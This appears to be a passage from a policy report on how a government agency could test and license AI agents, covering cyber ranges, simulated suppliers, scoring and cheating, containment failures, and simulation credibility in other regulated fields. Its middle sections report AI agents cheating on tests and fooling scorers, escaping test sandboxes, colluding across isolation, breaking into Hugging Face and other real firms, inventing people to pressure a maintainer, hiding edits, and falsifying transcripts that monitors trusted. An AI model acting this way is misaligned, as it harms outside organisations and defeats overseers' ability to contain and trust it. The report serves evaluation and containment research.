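UK AISI has published more about its ranges than most government testers have about theirs. In the best known, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected database. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four subnets, and a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps in nine milestones, including reconnaissance, password theft and movement from one machine to another.

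Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later finished in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The first version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment.

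The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, trying 50 passwords in a minute may lock the account and alert a security officer. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

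UK AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with three separate Windows domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. The builders planted no route for the attacker. In results published in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

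This network was better defended, but it still had no security team or cloud services. The builders had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. They had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pass off their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This error made the task easier than the builders intended, and a tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed it.

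"Hardened" has no agreed meaning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the private testing company Irregular, found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets" by the same model that solved Zero Energy. Both findings may be correct, since the targets were different. A certificate stating that a model "cannot breach a hardened network" would mean little without a description of the network.

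### Simulated suppliers, clerks and fraudsters

The invoice agent deals with people all day, and people are harder to simulate than software. The simplest substitute is a script that sends a fixed e-mail and a fixed reply. This treats every agent alike, but it fails when an agent asks a question that the script's author did not foresee. A language model can also respond to unexpected questions. τ-bench, a benchmark released in 2024, uses one to play the customers of a shop and an airline. A program then compares the company's database with the state that correct service would have produced.

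A supplier played by a language model may be a poor copy of a real one. Language models tend to be polite and clear, but a supplier the agent hasn't paid for two months may be neither. A model playing the fraudster may refuse to write a convincing forgery, or write 200 that resemble each other. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, the two may share habits of phrasing that make the forgeries unusually easy or hard to spot. The agency could show experienced accounts clerks a mix of real and simulated letters and ask which are which. Even if the clerks couldn't tell, the simulated suppliers might still send disputes or forgeries at the wrong rate.

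Human role-players avoid some of these problems but are much slower. NIST used people in its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme, launched in May 2024. The pilot tested chatbots at three levels. In model testing, testers sent a fixed set of prompts; in red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules; and in field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose in realistic conditions. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that had to avoid revealing television plots represented any system that holds private or dangerous information.

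NIST (2025) reported risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A television application's scores rose across the same three tests, from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. If NIST had used only fixed prompts, it would have missed most of the problems ordinary users had with the television application. The scores cannot show which application was safer, because NIST considers comparisons between different applications and tasks meaningless. The pilot was also small, and none of the chatbots could spend money.

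### What the record must contain

Testers can judge only what they have recorded. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned logs that reveal tampering, and measures of the process as well as the outcome, such as how often an agent broke a constraint on the way to its goal. For the invoice agent, the log should include each document it opened, each command it sent, each reply it received, the exact version of its instructions, and the instructions given to the simulated suppliers. If the agent paid a forged invoice, the testers would want to know whether it had been careless or whether the simulated supplier had confirmed the new account by mistake.

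### Scoring by program

The cheapest way to score a run is with a program that checks the state of the mock company when the run ends. The program gives the same result every time and can score thousands of runs overnight. But its author must foresee every right and wrong way of doing the task. For example, if the program checks only that each payment went to the account on file, an agent would pass even if it first replaced that account with the fraudster's and then paid it.

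Programming benchmarks show how common such faults are, even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software, and automated tests check the model's repairs. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 of the problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4 per cent of them.

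Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under another name failed. Others were too broad. One problem described a single fault, but its tests also checked repairs to two more. About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, were faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, which left hardly any room to measure further progress.

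Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31, and in its written reasoning for one, it used what it recalled of the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions, so they had evidently seen some of them in training. Keeping test data secret, as in the sequestered testbed programme that NIST announced, helps prevent this.

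OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of these problems are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent are unsolvable. The second figure is lower partly because OpenAI also counted solvable problems as broken, including some whose tests accepted incomplete repairs.

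In licensing, a test that is too lax is worse than one that is too strict. An overly strict test may keep a good invoice agent off the market until its developer complains, but a lax one lets a bad agent through, and nobody who benefits has a reason to object. Lax tests are also harder to find. OpenAI's first audit examined only problems that the model often failed, where wrongly accepted answers would rarely turn up. A licensing agency should therefore also check a random sample of the runs that its scoring program passed.

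### Human and model judges

People can recognise good conduct that a scoring program was not written to detect, but they are slow and often disagree. In the ARIA pilot, seven annotators worked through 508 conversations. In 111 of 964 judgements, they could not decide whether the application had broken its rules, even though the subjects were recipes, travel and television. People who used the travel application gave it a lower risk score (1.67) than the annotators who studied the field-test conversations (3.06), possibly because a user cannot always tell that a recommended bus does not exist.

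Many testers now have a language model judge the record. This is much cheaper than human review and handles unforeseen behaviour better than a fixed program. OpenAI's second audit gives a rough idea of how model reviewers compare with human ones. Models investigated 286 suspect problems, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each problem, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. Lax tests were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the models did so for only 4.1 per cent. If the engineers were right, the models missed many lax tests, the fault that matters most to a certifier.

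A model judge can also be vulnerable to the same attack as the system under test. If text hidden in a forged invoice gets the agent to pay, it might also lead the judge to score the payment as proper. For the invoice agent, it would make sense to have a program check the ledger and a model read every log for odd conduct. Accounts clerks could then examine the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

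### When the system cheats

A system under test may find a way to score well without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Similarly, the invoice agent might find a file that lists the fraudulent suppliers and refuse to pay exactly those. It would get a perfect score but might still pay a real fraudster.

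METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide how to count cheating when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

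| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

If a law had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed if cheating attempts were counted as failures, but failed if the same attempts were counted as successes or left out. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which were the most informative for a strong model.

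For a licence, the agency would have to choose a rule for scoring cheating before the test and publish it. It should also report the cheating separately, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test when the work is hard may do the same in an accounts department. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Repeating the runs

Language models do not act the same way each time, so one run shows little more than that a result is possible. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate. The newer version finished it in 6 of 10, for an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the results alone do not show that the newer version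 was better, though its success on Cooling Tower supports that conclusion.

The agency should choose how to score repeated attempts according to the claim it is testing. One success in several attempts may be enough to cause concern about a dangerous capability, but a claim of reliable service requires the agent to succeed every time. If an agent handles a certain kind of request correctly with probability p, and attempts are independent, its chance of handling k such requests without a failure is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, this is only 43 per cent. τ-bench uses a measure of this kind, and agents with good average scores often look much less dependable on it.

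Free software can do some of the routine work. UK AISI's Inspect is a widely used framework for running evaluations. NIST released Dioptra in July 2024 and says it could help developers and users measure how certain attacks degrade a system's performance. An agency might use such a tool to test a system on the same month of invoices, first with none poisoned, then with a few, then with many. Neither package provides the mock company.

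The runs themselves can be fairly cheap. UK AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A hundred runs at $429 each would cost about $43,000. Results should include the token limit, because UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more.

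### How quickly a test wears out

Building the tests is the larger expense, and they soon become too easy for new models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Smaller tests have had much the same problem. UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 two models had near-perfect results on them, even under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

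Models are improving so quickly that it is difficult to plan a range. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length slightly more than doubles in the five months that a range like Zero Energy takes to build. For a range to stay difficult for a year after opening, its tasks would need to be about 12 times (2^(17/4.7)) as long as the longest that models can complete when building starts. This is only a rough guide, because UK AISI measured the trend on narrow tasks. Two later models also exceeded the trend, so even tasks that long might not have stayed difficult for the year.

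A test still has some use after models can solve it. If a model solves The Last Ones, an agency knows that the model can attack a weakly defended network, and a licence rule could rely on that for years. But the agency can no longer tell which of two strong models is more dangerous, or how far their abilities exceed what the test measures. For the invoice agent, a perfect score on 200 forgeries may mean that the agent is very careful, or that its developer has seen enough earlier forgeries to train it on that style. The agency would need new forgeries regularly, preferably from people who follow what real fraudsters are doing.

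Building and scoring a simulated environment requires a permanent staff. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. A research group can do that, but a licensing authority that skipped an application would keep a product off the market.

New tests also make it harder to compare results over time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. To find out whether this year's invoice agent was more careful than last year's, an agency would have to run both on the new tests. It could require developers to keep old versions available as a condition of the licence.

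## Keeping the tested system inside the test

Each outside service that builders connect to a mock company makes it more realistic. If the invoice agent can look up a supplier's real website, download real software packages and send e-mail through a commercial provider, it works much as it would in a customer's office. But each connection also lets the agent's actions reach people outside the test. The builders can replace the connections with imitations, but this takes work and leaves gaps. In the summer of 2026, several developers and one government institute found that their tests of hacking ability had spilled onto the real internet.

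Sealing the test environment can create a risk if it makes a task impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent in training, working without internet access, received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. A tester who cuts off the internet therefore also has to check that every task can be done without it.

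### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Both ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

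Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they mainly tried to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

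The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. On 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service. The responders rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way to exchange messages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

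### Connections left open by mistake

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations from test environments at Irregular, the private company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

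In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

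Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this account in a follow-up assessment in September. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

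The follow-up also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had good reason to look for break-ins.

Meta had a similar accident. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the company disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

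### UK AISI's 122 runs

The closest precedent for a state facility is an incident at UK AISI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

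In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

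Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent) contained at least one such action, as did one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. Some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

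The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that all these cases shared the same failure, a lack of monitoring. That describes UK AISI and Anthropic better than OpenAI, where a monitoring tool had warned staff two weeks before the attack and they let the run continue.

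### What a state facility would be responsible for

If a government test damages a company, it is not obvious who should pay. The agency designed the test, the developer supplied a model without its filters, and a contractor may have left a connection open. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew the source, and in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes discretionary policy decisions and the work of independent contractors. An agency could argue that allowing internet access for realism was such a decision. A licensing law could avoid this by requiring the agency to compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was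 at fault.

Whoever hires a contractor to build a test environment still needs to check the work. All four of Anthropic's break-ins came from environments built by one partner, and neither company had verified that the environments were sealed. Noqta, a secondary source, reports that an OpenAI model also attacked a real website from a misconfigured test at Irregular. A few specialist firms build many of these environments, so one bad configuration can affect several developers, as well as a government if it buys from the same firms.

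The agency would also need outside investigators to examine its accidents. According to The Decoder, METR argues that independent investigators need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A government facility could provide the records and the staff, but the training data belong to the developer, so the access agreement would have to cover those data before an accident happened.

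During a test of hacking ability, the system under test might gain access to unreleased weights, which are also at risk from outside thieves. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in the company's research systems. OpenAI later moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage and began changing their keys. A facility can reduce this risk by running the weights on one set of machines and the agent's commands on another, with only text passing between them. If it tests models from several developers, it should also keep each developer's weights separate, because one break-in could otherwise expose them all.

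The versions that testers run are often more dangerous than the released products. After the attack, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models compromised systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Anthropic examined three break-ins in depth and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three. So a test facility that removes safeguards needs stronger containment than an ordinary customer does, even if it runs only a few dozen agents.

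### Remedies and their price

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Physically isolated network | Leaves no link to the outside | The agency must hold the weights and the computers to run them, and can use no live services. |
| Recorded copy of the internet | Lets the agent read real pages without contacting anyone | Pages go out of date, and forms, log-ins and replies do not work. |
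| Independent monitoring | Has people outside the test team watch commands and traffic as they happen | Staff must be on duty day and night, and will spend time on false alarms. |
| Emergency stop | Ends one run, or every run of a model | False alarms destroy the results of runs that may take days. |
| Staged access | Opens connections one at a time, after good conduct in a more closed setting | Each stage uses up time in a review that may last only 30 days. |

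The new rules at OpenAI and Anthropic restrict network access but do not require physical isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to use a sealed environment by default when they test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. The environment's only connection is to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network controls around its high-risk tests and allows them internet access only through a service that supplies stored copies of pages.

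The invoice agent could do much of its work, such as checking a supplier's address, using stored pages. It could not use them to telephone the supplier or log in to the bank, so the agency would have to build imitations of those services. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm before each run that the task can be solved. UK AISI is adding similar checks.

Monitoring has to work even when the system misleads the monitor. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its accidents. Those that block actions during a run reliably caught the bad conduct. One that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the transcript, always on a small scale. Singh and colleagues treat attacks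 on the test apparatus and its records as a main way such evidence can fail. A facility should therefore record network traffic on machines that the agent cannot reach, and compare it with the agent's own log.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned its methods knowing what had happened. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. This change addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. UK AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Internet access used to be standard in its cyber testing, but it will now require a reason for each grant.

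Staged access can begin with a test of the containment itself. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for a way out of the test environment before the real test starts. This search should happen without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions, which may turn out to be false.

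Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent further incidents as agents improve. Even if an agency followed every rule here, a model could still find a weakness nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Whether to test such systems at all

These accidents raise the objection that governments should not test dangerous systems, since the tests themselves caused the harm. Anthropic says hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such conduct, because they reward persistence and testers run them thousands of times. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American.

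The usual reply is that release would then be the first test. UK AISI argues similarly that it exists to find such behaviour before capable systems are widely deployed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, called the AISI experiment good science, although he thought monitoring should have been running from the start. The argument is strong for a product that will be sold anyway, because customers would otherwise be the first to encounter the behaviour, probably without complete records or anyone able to stop every copy at once. It is weaker for the July attack, because the prototype mostly responsible was never meant for release.

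The reply also depends on the assumption that an untested system goes on sale. Under a licensing law, an authority could postpone both the test and the release until it had a facility that could hold the system. Anthropic did something similar when it paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. But the developer would still have the model and could run it internally, and the attack on Hugging Face started from a developer's internal test. Postponing the government test would not protect the public from such an attack unless the law also set containment rules for developers.

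The objection is strongest against running an unprotected model on a hacking task with live internet access. Before allowing such a test, an authority should have to show that a sealed one could not provide the information it needs. The objection is much weaker against testing whether the invoice agent pays forged invoices, because the agency can itself provide the suppliers, the bank and the fraudster.

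## How regulators in other fields come to accept a simulation

Testing the invoice agent in a sealed mock company protects real banks and suppliers. For the result to support a licence, someone must also show that the mock company resembles a real one closely enough. Regulators of medical devices and transport have dealt with this problem for longer than AI testers have. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) write in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* that simulated tests of trains, aircraft and cars earn "certification credit" only if the developer can justify treating the simulation as a trustworthy replica of the real equipment and its surroundings. They would still run some of the tests on the real equipment.

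### Verification, validation and credibility

The most explicit general method comes from medicine. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), guidance that does not bind manufacturers.

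In a webinar on the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) distinguished verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the software solves the model's equations correctly and how large the numerical error is. It needs no real-world data. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real world accurately, which requires real observations independent of the data used to build the model. In the mock company, verification would show that the simulated bank's ledger always balances, but finding out whether the simulated suppliers dispute bills as often as real ones do would require validation.

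A model's credibility is the trust that the evidence justifies in its predictions for a stated use. To describe that use, the manufacturer first poses a specific question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but the manufacturer could ask whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to meet. The manufacturer then sets out the context of use, which covers what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

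The manufacturer then assesses the model risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much the decision relies on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision, from inconvenience to death. Model risk determines how good the evidence for the model has to be, and is not a measure of how good the model is. For example, a manufacturer might compare the model with one physical sample, with several, or with enough for a statistical conclusion, and a higher risk calls for more samples.

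There is no formula for the overall judgement. Brent Craven, another scientist at the FDA webinar, said that it often depends on justification. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to justify the evidence twice, when they plan it and again when they have the results. When a listener asked whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in the highest risk class, the FDA reviewer Finn Donaldson replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". He thought a mixture of simulated and clinical data would be easier.

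By this logic, the authority would need very good evidence that the mock company is a reliable test before licensing the invoice agent on that test alone. The test's influence on the decision would be as high as possible, and a wrong decision could cost thousands of firms money. The authority could reduce that influence by also requiring a supervised trial at a few real companies.

Manufacturers mostly use such models for much smaller questions. ASME's worked example of the method, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), concerns the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. The model is used only to identify which tray size is the worst case for fatigue testing.

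The FDA's guidance covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes machine learning. For hybrids of the two, its scientists advise manufacturers to separate the parts as far as possible and assess each by its own methods. The mock company is such a hybrid, because its bank follows fixed rules and a language model plays its suppliers. A separate draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, was written for AI models that supply evidence about drugs, not for language models that imitate people. The Digital Medicine Society summarises it as a seven-step process that again combines influence and consequence.

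Population-based validation, one kind of evidence in the device guidance, would suit the simulated suppliers. The manufacturer compares the whole group of virtual patients with data on the real population, rather than matching each virtual patient to a real individual. A tester could likewise check whether 300 simulated suppliers, taken together, send duplicates, complaints and changes of bank details at realistic rates.

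### Four simulations that authorities rely on

| Simulation | What it replaces | Real data behind it | Who checks it | Real-world testing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Animal trials of insulin-control algorithms | Measurements on healthy people and on patients | The FDA | Clinical trials |
| Flight simulator | Much of the training and examination in real aircraft | Recorded test flights | The aviation authority, before first use and regularly afterwards | Supervised flights with passengers |
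| Simulated driving | Part of the testing on tracks and roads | Comparison runs with real vehicles | The vehicle-approval authority or a technical service | Track and road tests, and reports on vehicles in use |
| Nuclear weapons codes | Explosive tests | More than 1,000 past US tests and new laboratory experiments | The weapons laboratories, which review each other's work, and outside panels | Non-nuclear experiments, inspection of stored weapons and flights with dummy warheads |

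### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and an algorithm decides how much insulin to give. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Researchers used to test such algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator that replaced the animals. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with its own values for the 26 free parameters of a model of how the body handles glucose and insulin. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three commercial sensors and the delays with which insulin from two pumps reaches the blood. The researchers validated the virtual patients by checking that the simulations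 reproduced the spread of real patients' responses to insulin, glucose records from children in clinical trials, and episodes of moderate hypoglycaemia that doctors had induced in adults.

The FDA accepted the diabetes simulator in January 2008. In April it allowed a human trial of an algorithm based solely on simulated tests. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody has since used animal experiments to design such algorithms. Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, shows a testing procedure in which the Jaeb Center, a research organisation, held a full copy of the simulator, so researchers did not have sole control of the test their own algorithms had to pass.

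The simulator that the FDA accepted had a narrow scope. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) states that it was valid for a single meal only. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would not be realistic, because a real patient's response to insulin changes during the day and a virtual patient's did not. The data behind the virtual patients were also indirect. Visentin writes in a doctoral thesis that the researchers had fitted the model to data from 204 healthy people. To create virtual patients with diabetes, they kept the variation between healthy adults and changed some of the averages.

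Human trials then showed that the simulator had understated one of the main dangers of the treatment. Hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014). Dalla Man and colleagues revised the model so that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a threshold. They fitted this part of the model to measurements from 32 patients down to a glucose level of 60 mg/dl, then used it to predict the remaining measurements. The predictions were too low, as they had expected, because this test version left out the hormones the body uses to raise its glucose again. The full simulator includes one of these hormones, glucagon.

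*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, by Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, describes a later version that extended the simulator's valid use to a whole day. Kovatchev and colleagues had stressed from the start that the simulator was no substitute for clinical trials. If the FDA had accepted it as a substitute, the error would probably have been discovered only after doctors had begun prescribing the devices.

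### Flight simulators

A flight simulator tests a real pilot in a simulated aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies simulators at four levels, A to D, under Part 60 of its regulations. In a simulator at Level D, the highest, an experienced airline pilot can complete the training for a new type of aircraft without flying the real one. The pilot's first real flights in that type may then carry passengers, with an instructor or check pilot supervising.

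To get a flight simulator qualified, its operator has to show that it responds as the real aircraft did in recorded test flights. In a normal take-off, for example, the simulator's airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the recorded values, its pitch angle within 1.5 degrees and its height within 20 feet. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the aircraft. The operator repeats the measurements in stages throughout the year, and FAA inspectors return regularly.

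A simulator can meet these tolerances in ordinary flight and still mislead pilots in conditions that the test flights did not cover. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York after the co-pilot's rudder movements broke off the tail fin, killing 265 people. US accident investigators concluded that one of the airline's simulator exercises could have led him to overestimate wake turbulence and how forcefully to react to it. Test flights also provided little data on full stalls, because test pilots rarely take an airliner far into one. After a stall accident killed 50 people in 2009, Congress required airlines to train pilots for full stalls, and in 2016 the FAA set standards for simulating them.

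### Automated driving

Proving an automated car safe through road tests alone would take an impractical number of miles. Regulators therefore let manufacturers use simulated driving as part of their evidence, provided the manufacturers show that the simulation is credible. The main European text, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, travel between fixed points on a predefined route, or park themselves. UN Regulation 157 covers a narrower system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways. The UN forum for vehicle rules had set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving.

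The reasoning in the EU regulation is much the same as in the FDA's guidance. The manufacturer must document what its simulation is for, where the data came from, how it verified the software, and how closely simulated runs match physical ones. The approval authority or its technical service reviews this evidence. It also examines the manufacturer's safety management and has the real vehicle tested on a track and on the road. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-related occurrences.

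Engineers know the physics of braking and can measure a particular car on a particular surface, but they have no comparable equations for a cyclist who hesitates at a junction or a driver who waves another car through. Driving simulations need models of these people, usually based on recorded traffic, but real people may treat an automated car differently from an ordinary one. This makes driving the closest of the four cases to the invoice agent. European regulators still require physical tests and monitoring alongside the simulation.

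### The nuclear stockpile

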